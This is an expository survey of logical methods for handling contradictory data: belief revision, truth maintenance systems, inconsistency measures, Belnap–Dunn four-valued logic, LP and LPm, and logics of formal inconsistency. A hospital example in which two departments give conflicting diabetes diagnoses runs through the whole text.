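Success makes the final diagnosis depend on the order in which reports arrive, and under some theories of repeated revision the earlier report is lost entirely. Under one of the postulates that Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed in 1997, if q implies ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q. If the hospital treats its rules as part of the logic, so that T2 implies ¬T1, then hearing from the clinic and then the laboratory leaves it with the same beliefs as hearing only from the laboratory.

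Preferring the newest report makes sense when the world has changed, as when a patient has gained weight. But the two diagnoses concern the same condition, and a report isn't more accurate just because it arrived later.

Another option, called semi-revision, is to add the new report despite the temporary inconsistency, then remove whichever entry has less value. This requires ranking the entries. If the hospital has no reason to prefer either diagnosis, it can remove both. It then keeps O and the rules but loses D, which both diagnoses supported.

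### Recording what each conclusion depends on

A truth maintenance system is a component that works alongside a reasoning program and records why the program holds each conclusion. Jon Doyle built an influential one in 1979. It marks every statement "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). A justification for a statement lists what must be in and, optionally, what must be out. In the diabetes example:

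1. T1 is in because the clinic reported it and nothing suggests that the clinic is mistaken. D is in because T1 is.
2. The laboratory's report brings T2 in, on similar terms. T1 and T2 together justify a node marked as a contradiction.
3. The system traces that node back to the assumptions behind it, namely that the clinic is not mistaken and that the laboratory is not. The registry plays no part, so O is safe.
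4. The system picks a culprit, say the clinic, and records a reason to think that the clinic is mistaken.
5. T1 goes out. D stays in because T2 also supports it.

This is more careful than deleting entries, because the record shows exactly which conclusions the change affects. But step 4 can be arbitrary. The lecture *Dealing with Inconsistencies within JTMS* gives a case in which retracting any one of three assumptions would restore consistency, and the choice depends on how the algorithm happens to run.

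Johan de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, raised a more basic objection. If A and B contradict each other, Doyle's system lets the program work with either one, but never both at once. The contradiction shows only that the program should avoid conclusions that depend on A and B together. Conclusions from either one alone may still be useful. De Kleer's work included finding faults in electronic circuits, where the program assumes that every component works and then looks for the assumptions that conflict with the measurements. This task involves comparing rival explanations, which is harder in a system that can hold only one at a time.

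His system labels each statement with the sets of assumptions from which it follows. Let a be the assumption that the clinic's entry is right, b that the laboratory's is right, and c that the registry's is right, and treat the rules as certain. The labels are then:

- T1: {a}
- T2: {b}
- O: {c}
- D: {a} or {b}

The system also records {a, b} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that cannot hold together. The label for D omits {a, c} because {a} is enough. To find out whether D holds under a combination of assumptions, the system only has to check whether it includes a or b. Three assumptions allow eight combinations, and the nogood rules out the two that contain both a and b. Of the remaining six, the largest are {a, c} and {b, c}. The patient has type 1 under one and type 2 under the other, and has diabetes and blood group O under both.

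This is close to what a sensible human reader would conclude, and the order of arrival makes no difference. It doesn't prove D, though, because D doesn't follow from {c} alone. If both departments are wrong, the patient may not have diabetes. The system also doesn't determine which diagnosis the doctor should act on. De Kleer says that it is not suited to every task. It is best at finding all the solutions, and does unnecessary work when a program needs only one. With n assumptions there can be up to 2^n combinations, and the labels can also become exponentially large.

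### The price of a consistent store

De Kleer's store is inconsistent as a whole, so it loses some of the simplicity that makes consistency attractive. A consistent knowledge base gives the doctor a single diagnosis to act on. It also lets the designer use classical logic and its standard tools without modification. Hunter and Nuseibeh (1995), in *Managing Inconsistent Specifications*, argue for living with inconsistency in software development, but they grant that classical logic has intuitive rules, well-understood proof methods and a lot of existing software.

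It can be hard to find out whether the data are consistent. In propositional logic, where each basic statement is either true or false, deciding whether the stored statements can all be true together is NP-complete, and every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Modern solvers handle many large practical cases, but a hospital has no guarantee that they will handle its own. The problem is harder in first-order logic, which can also express statements about "every" patient and "some" patient. A systematic search will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but it may run forever if there is none, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether there is a contradiction.

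Restricting the language can make consistency checking decidable. Hunter and Nuseibeh do this by leaving out function symbols (such as "the mother of", which a program can apply repeatedly to generate endless new terms) and allowing only simple general rules. Looking up whether one patient has two diagnoses is easy in any language, but consistency is hard to check when rules interact in long chains, as they often do in large knowledge bases. Alonso-Jiménez, Borrego-Díaz and Chávez-González, in *Inconsistency, Logic Databases, and Ontologies*, observe that larger knowledge bases are less likely to be consistent, and that revising them to make them consistent is computationally intractable.

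Removing a contradiction destroys evidence that no amount of computation can restore. Hunter and Konieczny, in *Approaches to Measuring Inconsistent Information*, stress that having no information about a fact is different from having contradictory information about it. If a hospital deletes both diagnoses, the patient's record looks the same as that of a patient nobody has tested. If it deletes only T1, the doctor sees only "type 2" and has no reason to order another test. Either way, the hospital loses the evidence that somebody made a mistake. Archiving the deleted entries helps only if people or programs consult the archive, and then they are using the contradictory entries again.

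Hunter and Konieczny also warn against resolving conflicts too early. While a team is gathering requirements for new software, two clients may want incompatible things. If the team immediately chooses between them, it makes the specification consistent but settles a design question before anybody has thought about it.

### Inconsistency as a signal

In two papers called "Making inconsistency respectable" (1991 and 1993), Dov Gabbay and Anthony Hunter rejected the assumption that an inconsistency is simply a defect to eliminate. Hunter (2000), in *Reasoning with inconsistency in structured text*, says that an inconsistency can indicate a problem, provide a starting point for resolving a conflict, or reveal an interesting anomaly. How to handle it should depend on the circumstances. A fraud investigator, for instance, would want to keep a suspect's conflicting tax forms.

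*Inconsistency handling in multiperspective specifications* (Finkelstein, Gabbay and colleagues, 1994) applied this approach to software projects whose participants describe the same system differently. Hunter and Nuseibeh develop it further, using rules of the form "inconsistency implies action". In one of their examples, the program asks the user to check the spelling if two databases are inconsistent when combined, the likely source of the conflict looks like a spelling mistake, and the program did not identify it as one in either of the previous two time steps. The last condition keeps the program from repeatedly making the same request.

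The action need not restore consistency. Hunter and Nuseibeh list four kinds: ignoring the conflict, working around it temporarily, removing it, and improving the situation without fully resolving it. If the clinic and the laboratory disagree about the diabetes patient, a hospital could have one rule to alert a doctor when treatment is due within a day, and another to flag both entries, order another test and wait when it is not. Waiting is then a reasoned decision, but the second rule should include a deadline, or the flag may stay there for years.

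In Hunter and Nuseibeh's wine warehouse example, a company called Acme, which has a poor credit rating, orders ten cases of Bordeaux that is near the end of its shelf life. The logistics manager's rule forbids sending the order to the warehouse because of the credit rating, while the chief wine taster's rule requires sending it because the wine won't keep. The program reasons in a weakened form of classical logic and labels every conclusion with the statements used to derive it. It derives both instructions, along with a conclusion that doesn't depend on the disputed rules, which is that somebody should check Acme's credit. If the facts about Acme and the wine are right, the labels show that the two rules are the likely source of the conflict. The program can then notify the two people who wrote them, or apply another rule that favors the more senior person.

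The example is appealing but constructed, and Hunter and Nuseibeh had not yet tried their method on a large industrial project. They also admit that choosing the right action remains difficult. A rule to side with the senior person is as arbitrary as deleting the older entry, except that someone has written it down where others can object to it. The approach still requires checking for inconsistencies, because a program can't react to one it hasn't found. But if the program reasons in a logic without explosion, an undetected conflict does limited damage.

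### Measuring how inconsistent a knowledge base is

Someone who keeps inconsistencies in the store needs to know which ones deserve attention. Knowing only that the store is inconsistent doesn't help with this, so logicians have proposed numerical measures of inconsistency. Many of them start from minimal inconsistent subsets, which are inconsistent sets of stored statements that become consistent if you remove any one member. The six statements in the diabetes example contain only one such set, made up of T1, T2 and the rule that nobody has both types.

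The simplest measure in Hunter and Konieczny's survey, the incompatibility ratio, divides the number of minimal inconsistent subsets by the number of stored statements. In the diabetes example, the ratio is 1/6. Adding 294 statements that conflict with nothing would reduce it to 1/300, although the patient's diagnosis would be no clearer.

Kevin Knight's measure uses probabilities. It asks for the highest number η (eta) such that every stored statement can have a probability of at least η at the same time. A consistent set scores 1, and a set containing a self-contradictory statement scores 0. To calculate η for the diabetes example, imagine three equally likely situations, in all of which the patient has diabetes and blood group O:

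- T1 is true, T2 is false, and the rule against having both holds.
- T1 is false, T2 is true, and the rule holds.
- T1 and T2 are both true, and the rule fails.

T1, T2 and the rule are each true in two of the three situations, so each has probability 2/3, and the other three statements have probability 1. The uncertainties of jointly inconsistent statements must add up to at least 1, so in any assignment at least one of these three has an uncertainty of at least 1/3, and therefore a probability of at most 2/3. Hence η is 2/3.

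Knight's measure distinguishes a conflict between a few statements from one spread over many. A book of 300 independent claims and a preface admitting an error scores 300/301, or about 0.997, while p and ¬p alone score 1/2. But the score does not depend on how many conflicts there are. A hospital with a hundred patients in the same position as ours would still score 2/3, and the score would not improve until the staff had resolved every case.

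A related score is more practical for deciding where to start. It counts the minimal inconsistent subsets that would disappear if you removed a given statement. In the diabetes example, T1, T2 and the rule against having both each score 1, while O and the other two rules score 0, so nobody needs to recheck the blood group. Suppose that ten patients have conflicting diagnoses and that the hospital stores the rule once, for everybody. Each diagnosis still scores 1, but the rule scores 10. The rule is then worth checking, because it may have an exception that nobody wrote down. But a high score is a poor reason to delete the rule, since it may have exposed ten real mistakes.

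Both measures also depend on how people divide the entries into statements, even when the facts about the patient stay the same. If a clerk combines the three diabetes rules into one statement, the ratio rises from 1/6 to 1/4. If the clerk instead combines the two diagnoses into one statement, "T1 and T2", Knight's measure falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Hunter and Konieczny defend some of this sensitivity, because a person who joins two statements with "and" may mean that they should be accepted or rejected together. Even so, comparing two hospitals' scores makes little sense unless they divide their records into statements in the same way.

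These numbers don't measure how much a conflict matters. Hunter and Konieczny give the example of two reports on a World Cup match that disagree about who won, and two others that disagree only about who refereed. A medical record that lists two blood groups for a patient can get the same score as one that lists two postcodes, even though only the conflict over blood groups puts the patient in danger during a transfusion.

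## How does a logic label a statement both true and false?

A logic can block explosion by letting an interpretation make a statement both true and false, so that contradictions have models. In the 1970s the logician Nuel Belnap proposed a logic of this kind for a question-answering computer that collects data from many sources. Michael Dunn had worked out the semantics in his 1966 dissertation. Logicians call the system Belnap–Dunn logic or first-degree entailment (FDE).

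### Belnap's four marks

Let a report that asserts a statement count as evidence for it, and a report that denies it count as evidence against it. Belnap's computer gives each basic statement one of four marks:

- t ("true"): there is evidence for the statement and none against it;
- f ("false"): there is evidence against it and none for it;
- b ("both"): there is evidence for it and evidence against it;
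- n ("neither"): there is no evidence either way.

The marks describe what sources have reported, which may not be true. Jakl (2025), in *Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science*, traces the four alternatives to sixth-century Indian logic but credits Belnap with seeing how useful they are for computers.

The marks of longer statements follow from the classical conditions for truth and falsity, except that the computer applies the two sets of conditions separately. *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2024) describes them as two independent classical valuations:

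- There is evidence for "not A" when there is evidence against A, and evidence against "not A" when there is evidence for A.
- There is evidence for "A and B" when there is evidence for each of them, and evidence against it when there is evidence against at least one.
- There is evidence for "A or B" when there is evidence for at least one of them, and evidence against it when there is evidence against each.

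"Not" therefore swaps t and f and leaves b and n alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* gives these tables for the other two connectives:

| A and B | B = t | B = b | B = n | B = f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = t | t | b | n | f |
| A = b | b | b | f | f |
| A = n | n | f | n | f |
| A = f | f | f | f | f |

| A or B | B = t | B = b | B = n | B = f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
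| A = t | t | t | t | t |
| A = b | t | b | t | b |
| A = n | t | t | n | n |
| A = f | t | b | n | f |

For instance, if T1 is b and O is t, then "T1 and O" is b, because there is evidence for both T1 and O and evidence against T1.

### The truth order and the information order

Belnap arranged the four values in two orders. In the truth order, f is at the bottom and t at the top, with b and n between them, neither above the other. "And" gives the highest value that is at or below both inputs, and "or" gives the lowest value that is at or above both. In the information order, n is at the bottom and b at the top, with t and f between them.

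A bilattice is a set of values with two such orders and a negation that reverses the truth order but preserves the information order. The computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg introduced bilattices as a generalisation of Belnap's values. Jakl writes each value as a pair, with evidence for the statement first and evidence against it second, so t = (1,0), f = (0,1), b = (1,1) and n = (0,0). Negation swaps the two numbers. Umberto Rivieccio proved that every well-behaved ("interlaced") bilattice consists of pairs like these, even when it has far more than four values.

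The information order also provides ways to combine reports, two of which Melvin Fitting describes in *Kleene's Logic, Generalized*. A consensus operator keeps only what two reports agree on, so t and f combine to n. The other operator, which Fitting named after gullibility, accepts everything in either report, so t and f combine to b. Belnap's computer uses this second operator.

If the computer accepts every report, the final mark is the same whatever order the reports arrive in. This is an advantage over belief revision, where the hospital's diagnosis depended on which department reported first. Jakl finds a similar idea in LVars, a type of shared variable for parallel programs, where nobody can predict which part will finish first. The drawback of accepting everything is that a statement's mark may only move up the information order, as *Multiple-valued Logics* explains. If a clinic withdraws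 a mistaken report, the computer cannot lower b back to f.

### What follows from contradictory premises?

FDE defines consequence using the designated (acceptable) values t and b, the two that include evidence for the statement. A conclusion follows from premises if it has a designated value under every assignment of marks that gives all the premises designated values. For a single premise, this means that the conclusion is never lower than the premise in the truth order.

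One assignment refutes both explosion and disjunctive syllogism. Let A be b and let B be f:

1. "Not A" is also b, so A and "not A" both have designated values. B does not, so B does not follow from them.
2. "A or B" is b, because b or f is b. So "A or B" and "not A" both have designated values, and B still does not.

The philosopher David Lewis uses the same counterexample in *Logic For Equivocators*. It shows where the derivation of "the patient is a stone" fails. If T2 is b and S is f, the step from T2 to "T2 or S" is fine, since "T2 or S" is b, but the last step goes from designated premises to a conclusion that is only false.

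If every basic statement is marked b, the tables make every longer statement b as well. So every knowledge base has at least one model in FDE, however contradictory it is. Conflicts also cannot spread to unrelated statements. If the premises and the conclusion have no basic statement in common, we can mark every basic statement in the premises b and every one in the conclusion n. The premises are then all b and the conclusion is n, so the conclusion does not follow. For example, a dispute about diabetes cannot establish anything about blood groups unless some stored statement connects the two.

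That proof also shows that FDE has no logical laws at all. Even "A or not A" is n when A is n.

The choice of designated values can change which inferences are valid. *Four-valued logics of truth, non-falsity, exact truth, and material equivalence* (2021) studies the logics that result from other choices. If only t is designated ("exact truth"), disjunctive syllogism becomes valid, because "not A" can be t only when A is f. But A and "not A" can then never both be acceptable, so explosion returns. Preserving non-falsity, with t and n as the designated values, makes the same inferences valid as designating t and b, since swapping b and n throughout leaves the tables the same.

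The logician Roman Suszko called many-valued logic "a magnificent conceptual deceit". He argued that there are really just two logical values, because validity depends only on whether a value is designated. This is right about validity, but a program still needs to distinguish t from b to evaluate compound statements. Both values are designated, but only b has a designated negation. Michael Dummett had earlier accepted finer distinctions between values for this reason.

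### The diabetes example with four values

Based only on the three sources' reports, T1, T2 and O are t, and D is n because nobody mentioned diabetes in general. This assignment is not a model of the knowledge base, since "not T1 or not T2" is f. At least one of the diagnoses must be b to satisfy that rule. The evidence against a diagnosis comes from the rule combined with the rival report.

There are 256 ways to give four marks to four basic statements, and 16 of them are models. One of these makes T1 and T2 both b, D f and O t. The three rules then have these values:

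- "not T1 or not T2" is b or b, which is b;
- "not T1 or D" is b or f, which is b;
- "not T2 or D" is b or f, which is b.

Every premise has a designated value and D doesn't, so D does not follow. O follows because it is stored, and "not O" does not follow because O is t in this model. The registry's entry is unaffected, but the doctor can no longer draw a conclusion that both departments would accept.

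Under FDE, T1 follows and "not T1" doesn't, because T1 is t in some of the models. The same goes for T2. A program that reports whatever follows would therefore answer "yes" if the doctor asked about type 1, and "yes" again for type 2, without a warning. The conflict appears only if the doctor asks whether the patient has both types. "T1 and T2" is b in all 16 models, so both it and its negation follow. A designer who wants to show the doctor the conflict has to make the program check for it.

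### LP and the return of D

Graham Priest's logic LP, short for "logic of paradox", uses the same tables without n. Priest published it in 1979, but F. G. Asenjo had proposed the same three-valued tables earlier. Since b and t are still designated and none of the counterexamples above used n, explosion and disjunctive syllogism fail in LP too, and D is still lost. The main difference is that "A or not A" becomes a law, because it is always t or b. A program's information can still leave a statement open in LP, but as in classical logic, this means the statement is true in some models and false in others.

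Priest, a dialetheist, takes b to mean that a statement really is both true and false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can also interpret the values as describing what somebody is committed to.

The assignment that removed D gives both T1 and T2 the value b, although the data require only one of them to have it. Priest's variant LPm, where m stands for "minimal", excludes such assignments. An LP model is minimal if no other model's set of basic statements marked b is a proper subset of its own. A conclusion follows in LPm if it has a designated value in every minimal model.

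LP allows 81 assignments to the four basic statements. Fourteen of them are models of the diabetes example, and only two are minimal:

| | T1 | T2 | D | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's diagnosis contested | b | t | t | t |
| Laboratory's diagnosis contested | t | b | t | t |

If T1 is b and T2 is t, then "not T2" is f, so "not T2 or D" can be designated only if D is. If T2 is b and T1 is t, the rule about type 1 requires D to be designated in the same way. So D follows in LPm, as does O, but "not D" and "not O" do not. LPm thus includes in its definition of consequence the policy of accepting no more contradictions than necessary, which Beall left to rational belief.

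When the data are consistent, the minimal models have no contradictions at all, so LPm gives exactly the same answers as classical logic. That is a big improvement on LP, in which even a perfectly clean database loses disjunctive syllogism. (Other logics get a similar result by adding an operator that declares particular statements consistent.)

The drawback of this improvement is that new information can cancel old conclusions. Under LPm, the hospital can derive "not T2" from the clinic's entry before the laboratory reports, but not afterwards. It could also lose the conclusion D if a specialist denied each diagnosis outright, because T1 and T2 would then both have to be b, and D could be f again. This seems right, since somebody would then have disputed all the evidence for diabetes.

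LPm also requires more computation than LP. To refute a conclusion in LP, a program needs to find only one suitable model, but in LPm it must also check that no other model has fewer contradictions. The preference for fewer contradictions is also an assumption about the world that can be wrong, for instance if the clinic and the laboratory both relied on the same mislabelled blood sample.

### When "both" meets "neither"

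One surprising entry in Belnap's tables combines two kinds of uncertainty into a definite answer. If A is b and B is n, "A and B" is f and "A or B" is t. For example, if the patient's type 1 diagnosis is b and the hospital has no information about whether the patient is left-handed, "the patient has type 1 and is left-handed" is plainly false, and the version with "or" is plainly true. Similarly, the rule "not T1 or D" is t when T1 is b and D is n, even though the diagnosis is in dispute and nobody has reported anything about D.

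There is a good defence of the table, because its marks only record evidence. Somebody has provided evidence against type 1, which is also evidence against "type 1 and left-handed". Nobody has provided evidence for left-handedness, so there is no evidence for the combination. Here f means only that there is evidence against the combination and none for it, not that the combination is false.

Basu (2026), in *How a computer might think*, changes the table by interpreting n as "not known yet", meaning that the computation is still running and may later produce a different value. Basu also adds a fifth value, u, for "unknowable". If A is b and B is n, "A and B" could become b, f or u depending on B's final value, so Basu marks it n. "A or B" is n for the same reason.

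In Belnap's system, when A is b and B is n, "A and B" will become b if B becomes t or b, and will stay f if B becomes f. There is evidence against "A and B" in all three cases, so that part of the answer is already settled, and Belnap's f records it whereas Basu's n does not.

Basu's logic also loses some familiar inferences. Addition, the step from A to "A or B", fails when A is b and B is n. If T1 is b and nobody has tested for type 2 yet, "T1 or T2" is n, so the hospital's rule about yearly eye examinations does not apply until the second result comes in. Half of the distributive laws fail too. For example, "A and (B or C)" no longer implies "(A and B) or (A and C)", though the reverse inference still holds.

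In a second version of the logic, u means that the system has hit an error, and any statement with a part marked u is itself u. Simplification, the step from "A and B" to A, then fails because Basu treats u as designated, or acceptable, along with t and b. If A is f and B is u, "A and B" is u and therefore acceptable, but A is not. It is hard to see why a knowledge base should accept an error as a premise. Basu has not yet produced a proof system for either version.

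### A computer-checked application

*A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (Kato, 2026) applies Belnap's original tables to strategic conflicts. The model is a graph of possible situations and the moves each side can make between them. An analyst gives each side's options one of the four marks, and a situation is feasible only to the extent that all of its options are. In Kato's example, two nations have the options of escalating or de-escalating, and the intelligence conflicts on whether one of them is able to escalate. Every situation in which that nation escalates is therefore marked b.

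To make a decision, the analyst has to convert the marks into "yes" or "no". Since t must become yes and f must become no, there are exactly four ways to do it:

| Kato's name | b becomes | n becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | no | no |
| Precautionary | yes | no |
| Optimistic | yes | yes |
| Contradiction-averse | no | yes |

Kato formalised much of this in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Lean code proves that the order and grouping of inputs to the four-valued "and" make no difference, that "A and A" equals A, that an input of f always gives f, and that an input of t leaves the other input unchanged. It also proves that moving a mark up the truth order never turns a yes into a no under any of the four conversions.

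Kato had originally required the same thing for the information order, but the Lean formalisation showed that this was a mistake. The conservative conversion, for instance, changes from yes to no when a report against a statement turns t into b. Only the precautionary conversion meets the original requirement. It accepts t and b, which are Belnap's designated values, and rejects f and n. This is a point in favour of Belnap's choice. In FDE, more evidence can make an accepted statement controversial but never unacceptable.

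Kato has proved the main safety theorem on paper, but it is not yet in Lean. It shows that no side can reach a catastrophic situation if everyone stays within a restricted set of safe situations.

Lean can check that theorems follow from the definitions, but not whether the definitions suit the problem. Kato says that b and n combine "pessimistically", but whether they do depends on what the options are. Suppose there is conflicting evidence about a rival's missiles and no information about its submarines. A situation in which the rival uses both combines b and n, which gives f. All four conversions turn f into "no", even the optimistic one, so the analyst would drop a dangerous situation that the evidence doesn't rule out.

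### Why a network needs sixteen values

Belnap's four values are designed for sources that report only "true" or "false". If the sources are themselves Belnap computers, they can also report b (both) or n (neither). If one computer reports to a server that a statement is t and another reports that it is b, the server could combine these into b, but the result would no longer show that one computer had found no evidence against the statement.

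Yaroslav Shramko and Heinrich Wansing's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that the server should record the set of marks it has received, here the set containing t and b. Four marks have 2^4 = 16 possible sets, including the empty set for a statement that no computer has reported on. If the server reports to a second server, that one needs 2^16 = 65,536 values, and the number grows the same way with each further server.

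Shramko and Wansing proved that the valid inferences for "and", "or" and "not" are still exactly those of FDE at every level. The reason is easiest to see if we sort the marks that reach the server into two groups: those without evidence against the statement (t and n) and those with it (b and f). In each group, one mark includes evidence for the statement (t or b) and the other doesn't (n or f). The server may have received either mark, both or neither, so there are four possibilities within each group.

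This uses two copies of Belnap's four-valued scheme, giving 4 × 4 = 16 values. Shramko and Wansing define a truth order on the sixteen values, and its "and", "or" and "not" operate on each group separately using Belnap's tables. Any sixteen-valued counterexample to an inference therefore contains a four-valued one, and combining two copies of a four-valued counterexample gives a sixteen-valued one.

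A logic with sixteen values can also order statements by falsity separately from truth. The falsity order has its own "and", "or" and "not", which also produce FDE. A language with both sets of connectives is more complicated, and logicians took several years to find a complete set of rules for it.

This is mostly good news for a designer, because adding another layer of servers does not require a new reasoning program. It also suggests that the additional values are useful for keeping records rather than drawing conclusions.

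### Using a classical reasoner

Description logics are languages for defining classes of things and the relations between them. They are the basis of OWL, the standard language for writing ontologies on the web. Programs that reason in description logics are fast and mature, but they use classical logic, in which a contradiction implies every statement (explosion). Logicians have developed four-valued description logics that avoid explosion without requiring new reasoning programs.

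The translation splits each class into two. It replaces T1, the class of people with type 1 diabetes, with T1⁺, the people for whom there is evidence of the disease, and T1⁻, the people for whom there is evidence against it. A classical reasoner treats these as two unrelated names, so a patient can belong to both without causing a contradiction, just as a person can be both tall and Norwegian. The stored statements no longer contain "not", because evidence for "not T1" is recorded as membership in T1⁻. The method works because Belnap's conditions for truth and falsity are independent.

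An author then has to decide what "everyone with type 1 has diabetes" should mean, since there are three reasonable translations:

- Material: everyone is in T1⁻ or in D⁺.
- Internal: everyone in T1⁺ is in D⁺.
- Strong: everyone in T1⁺ is in D⁺, and everyone in D⁻ is in T1⁻.

The material version is FDE's "not T1 or D", and as before, it doesn't let us conclude D. The internal version does. Suppose we use it for both rules about diabetes, and write the rule that nobody has both types as "everyone in T1⁺ is in T2⁻" and "everyone in T2⁺ is in T1⁻". The clinic's report places the patient in T1⁺, which puts them in D⁺ and T2⁻. The laboratory's report places them in T2⁺, which puts them in D⁺ and T1⁻. The registry's report places them in O⁺. Nothing puts the patient in D⁻ or O⁻, so T1 and T2 are b, while D and O are t.

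The doctor would probably want to see this, and an ordinary reasoner can find it without comparing models to find the minimal ones. But the internal version works in only one direction. If a later test shows that a patient doesn't have diabetes, the internal rule gives no evidence against type 1. The strong version does, so it is the better choice for definitions with no exceptions. None of the three restores disjunctive syllogism. If the hospital knows only that a patient has type 1 or type 2, and a test then counts against type 1, the program still can't conclude that the patient has type 2.

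### What "both" leaves out

The mark b doesn't record who made each report or how reliable they are. A diagnosis gets the same mark whether two specialists disagree after careful tests or a clerk contradicts ten specialists by pressing the wrong key. Repeating a report doesn't change the mark, so the computer doesn't count the same rumour twice, but it also ignores independent confirmation. The sixteen-valued server also loses this information, since it records that it has received t and b but not how many computers sent each one.

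Some of this is easy to fix within the theory of bilattices. In *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* (2022), each statement has a set of sources that call it true and a set that call it false. Ginsberg's operations work on sets like these. For "and", take the sources that support both halves and the sources that oppose at least one. For "or", take the sources that support at least one half and those that oppose both. If we count each department as opposing whatever its own diagnosis rules out, the diabetes example looks like this:

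| Statement | Sources for | Sources against | Belnap's mark from T1 = b and T2 = b |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | clinic | laboratory | b |
| T2 | laboratory | clinic | b |
| T1 or T2 | clinic, laboratory | none | b |
| T1 and T2 | none | clinic, laboratory | b |

Belnap's tables give all four statements the same mark. With the sources' names, we can see that both departments think the patient has one type or the other, and that neither thinks the patient has both. The doctor still can't tell from the names which department to believe, because a laboratory that ran the test twice appears in the table the same way as one that mixed up the samples.

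## How can classical reasoning be kept where nothing conflicts?

A hospital that replaces classical logic with LP because two departments disagree about one patient loses disjunctive syllogism for every patient, including those whose records contain no conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, paraconsistent logicians usually accept classical inferences in consistent contexts and reject explosion only to keep an inconsistency from spreading. LPm recovers the lost inferences by comparing models. Two broader families of logics also recover them, one by having somebody mark the statements that are safe to reason about classically, and the other by treating every statement as safe until a conflict turns up.

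### Marking a statement as consistent

The Brazilian logician Newton da Costa introduced a series of logics in the 1960s, called C1, C2 and so on. In C1, a statement A is "well-behaved" if "not (A and not A)" holds. A and "not A" don't imply every statement by themselves, but they do once we add that A is well-behaved. Compounds of well-behaved statements are also well-behaved.

Carnielli and Marcos, in *Ex Contradictione Non Sequitur Quodlibet*, describe a larger family that includes da Costa's systems, the logics of formal inconsistency (LFIs). Most of these add an operator ◦ to the language, and ◦A means "A is consistent". The restricted rule of explosion, which they call gentle, is

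◦A, A, ¬A ⊢ B

where ⊢ means that the statement on the right follows from those on the left. An LFI must not allow explosion from just A and ¬A, or from ◦A with only one of them.

LFI1, a three-valued LFI, makes the effect easy to calculate. It contains LP as a fragment, as *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* (2026) notes, and ◦A is f when A is b and t otherwise. Marking a statement as consistent therefore rules out every model in which it is b. The diabetes example has fourteen models in LP, and the marks reduce them as follows:

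| Mark added | Models left | Does D follow? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 14 | no |
| ◦D | 8 | no |
| ◦T1 | 4 | yes |
| ◦T1 or ◦T2 | 8 | yes |
| ◦T1 and ◦T2 | 0 | yes, with every other statement |

The disputed step uses T1, so T1 needs the mark, and marking D does not change the answer. The rule "not T1 or D" gives two cases. If "not T1" holds, then it, T1 and ◦T1 together imply everything, including D. In the other case D already holds, so D follows either way. *Positive, Negative, and Reliable Information in a First-Order Logic of Evidence* (Rodrigues and Coniglio, 2026) gives the general form of this inference as ◦A, A, ¬A ∨ B ⊢ B.

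By the same reasoning, T1 and the rule that nobody has both types imply "not T2". The laboratory's entry is still on file, so both T2 and its negation now follow. Marking T1 has only moved the conflict to T2. If somebody then marks T2 as well, gentle explosion applies and every statement follows, including, again, that the patient is a stone.

In the fourth row, the hospital can avoid choosing between the departments by recording only that at least one of the two diagnoses is consistent. D follows in both cases, but neither "not T1" nor "not T2" does.

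All classical inferences can be recovered in an LFI. Carnielli and Testa state a theorem about mbC, one of the simplest LFIs: if a conclusion follows from some premises in classical logic, it also follows in mbC once we add suitable consistency marks to the premises. The marks show what the classical reasoner took for granted. In our example, the reasoner assumed the consistency of one diagnosis to reach D, and of both to reach the stone.

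In mbC, ◦A ("A is consistent") implies that A and ¬A don't both hold, but the reverse doesn't follow, so a statement can be free of contradiction without counting as consistent. Carnielli and Marcos give the example of "It is raining in Ghent" and "It is not raining in Ghent", which contradict each other but needn't cause trouble until somebody adds that both are about the same moment. On this reading, ◦A means that A is precise enough for a contradiction of it to be real. An undated diagnosis could lack ◦ even if nobody has disputed it.

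### Who is entitled to set the mark?

In *An epistemic approach to paraconsistency*, Carnielli and Rodrigues interpret their logic in terms of evidence. On their account, accepting both A and ¬A as premises means only that there is evidence for each. For example, if two reliable doctors give incompatible diagnoses for the same symptoms, there is a reason to believe each diagnosis, although at most one is true. An inference is valid if there can't be evidence for its premises without evidence for its conclusion. They reject dialetheism, and in their logic a true contradiction implies everything.

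In their system, ◦A means that somebody has conclusively established whether A is true. It restores both the law "A or not A" and explosion for A. They include no rule for deriving ◦A, because they think that establishing the truth is a job for physicists, archaeologists or doctors, each with their own standards, and that logic is only for working out what follows from their findings.

This division of labour is reasonable, but the hospital must still decide which statements may be marked. If each department may mark its own diagnosis, explosion returns as soon as two departments mark conflicting ones. A program could refuse any mark that leaves the knowledge base without models, but then whichever diagnosis was marked first would take precedence. A better policy would reserve the mark for a result that both departments have agreed in advance to accept, such as that of a particular follow-up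 test.

An example from Carnielli and Testa shows how much a conclusion can depend on which statement is marked as consistent. A man has died in a remote place where only Adam and Bob were present, and the prosecutor initially believes that both are innocent. According to a police report, one of them murdered him, and Adam has several previous convictions for murder. The prosecutor therefore marks Bob's innocence as consistent. It then follows in the logic that Adam is guilty, so the prosecutor drops the contradictory belief that he is innocent. If Bob had been the one with the convictions, the same steps would have led to the conclusion that Bob was guilty. The derivation is valid, but the only evidence against Adam in particular is his record, and the prosecutor used it to decide which statement to mark.

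People can also disagree about the marks. One administrator might enter ◦T1 and another ¬◦T1. Two extensions of mbC treat this disagreement differently. In mbCciw, a statement is consistent exactly when it and its negation don't both hold, and the logic can contain the administrators' contradiction without implying everything. In mbCci, denying that a statement is consistent implies that it is contradictory, so ◦T1 and ¬◦T1 together imply everything. *A taxonomy for controlling (in)consistency* (2026) places these two logics at opposite ends of a hierarchy, with logics between them that control contradictions about marks, marks on marks and so on. For a hospital where several people can set marks, mbCciw looks safer.

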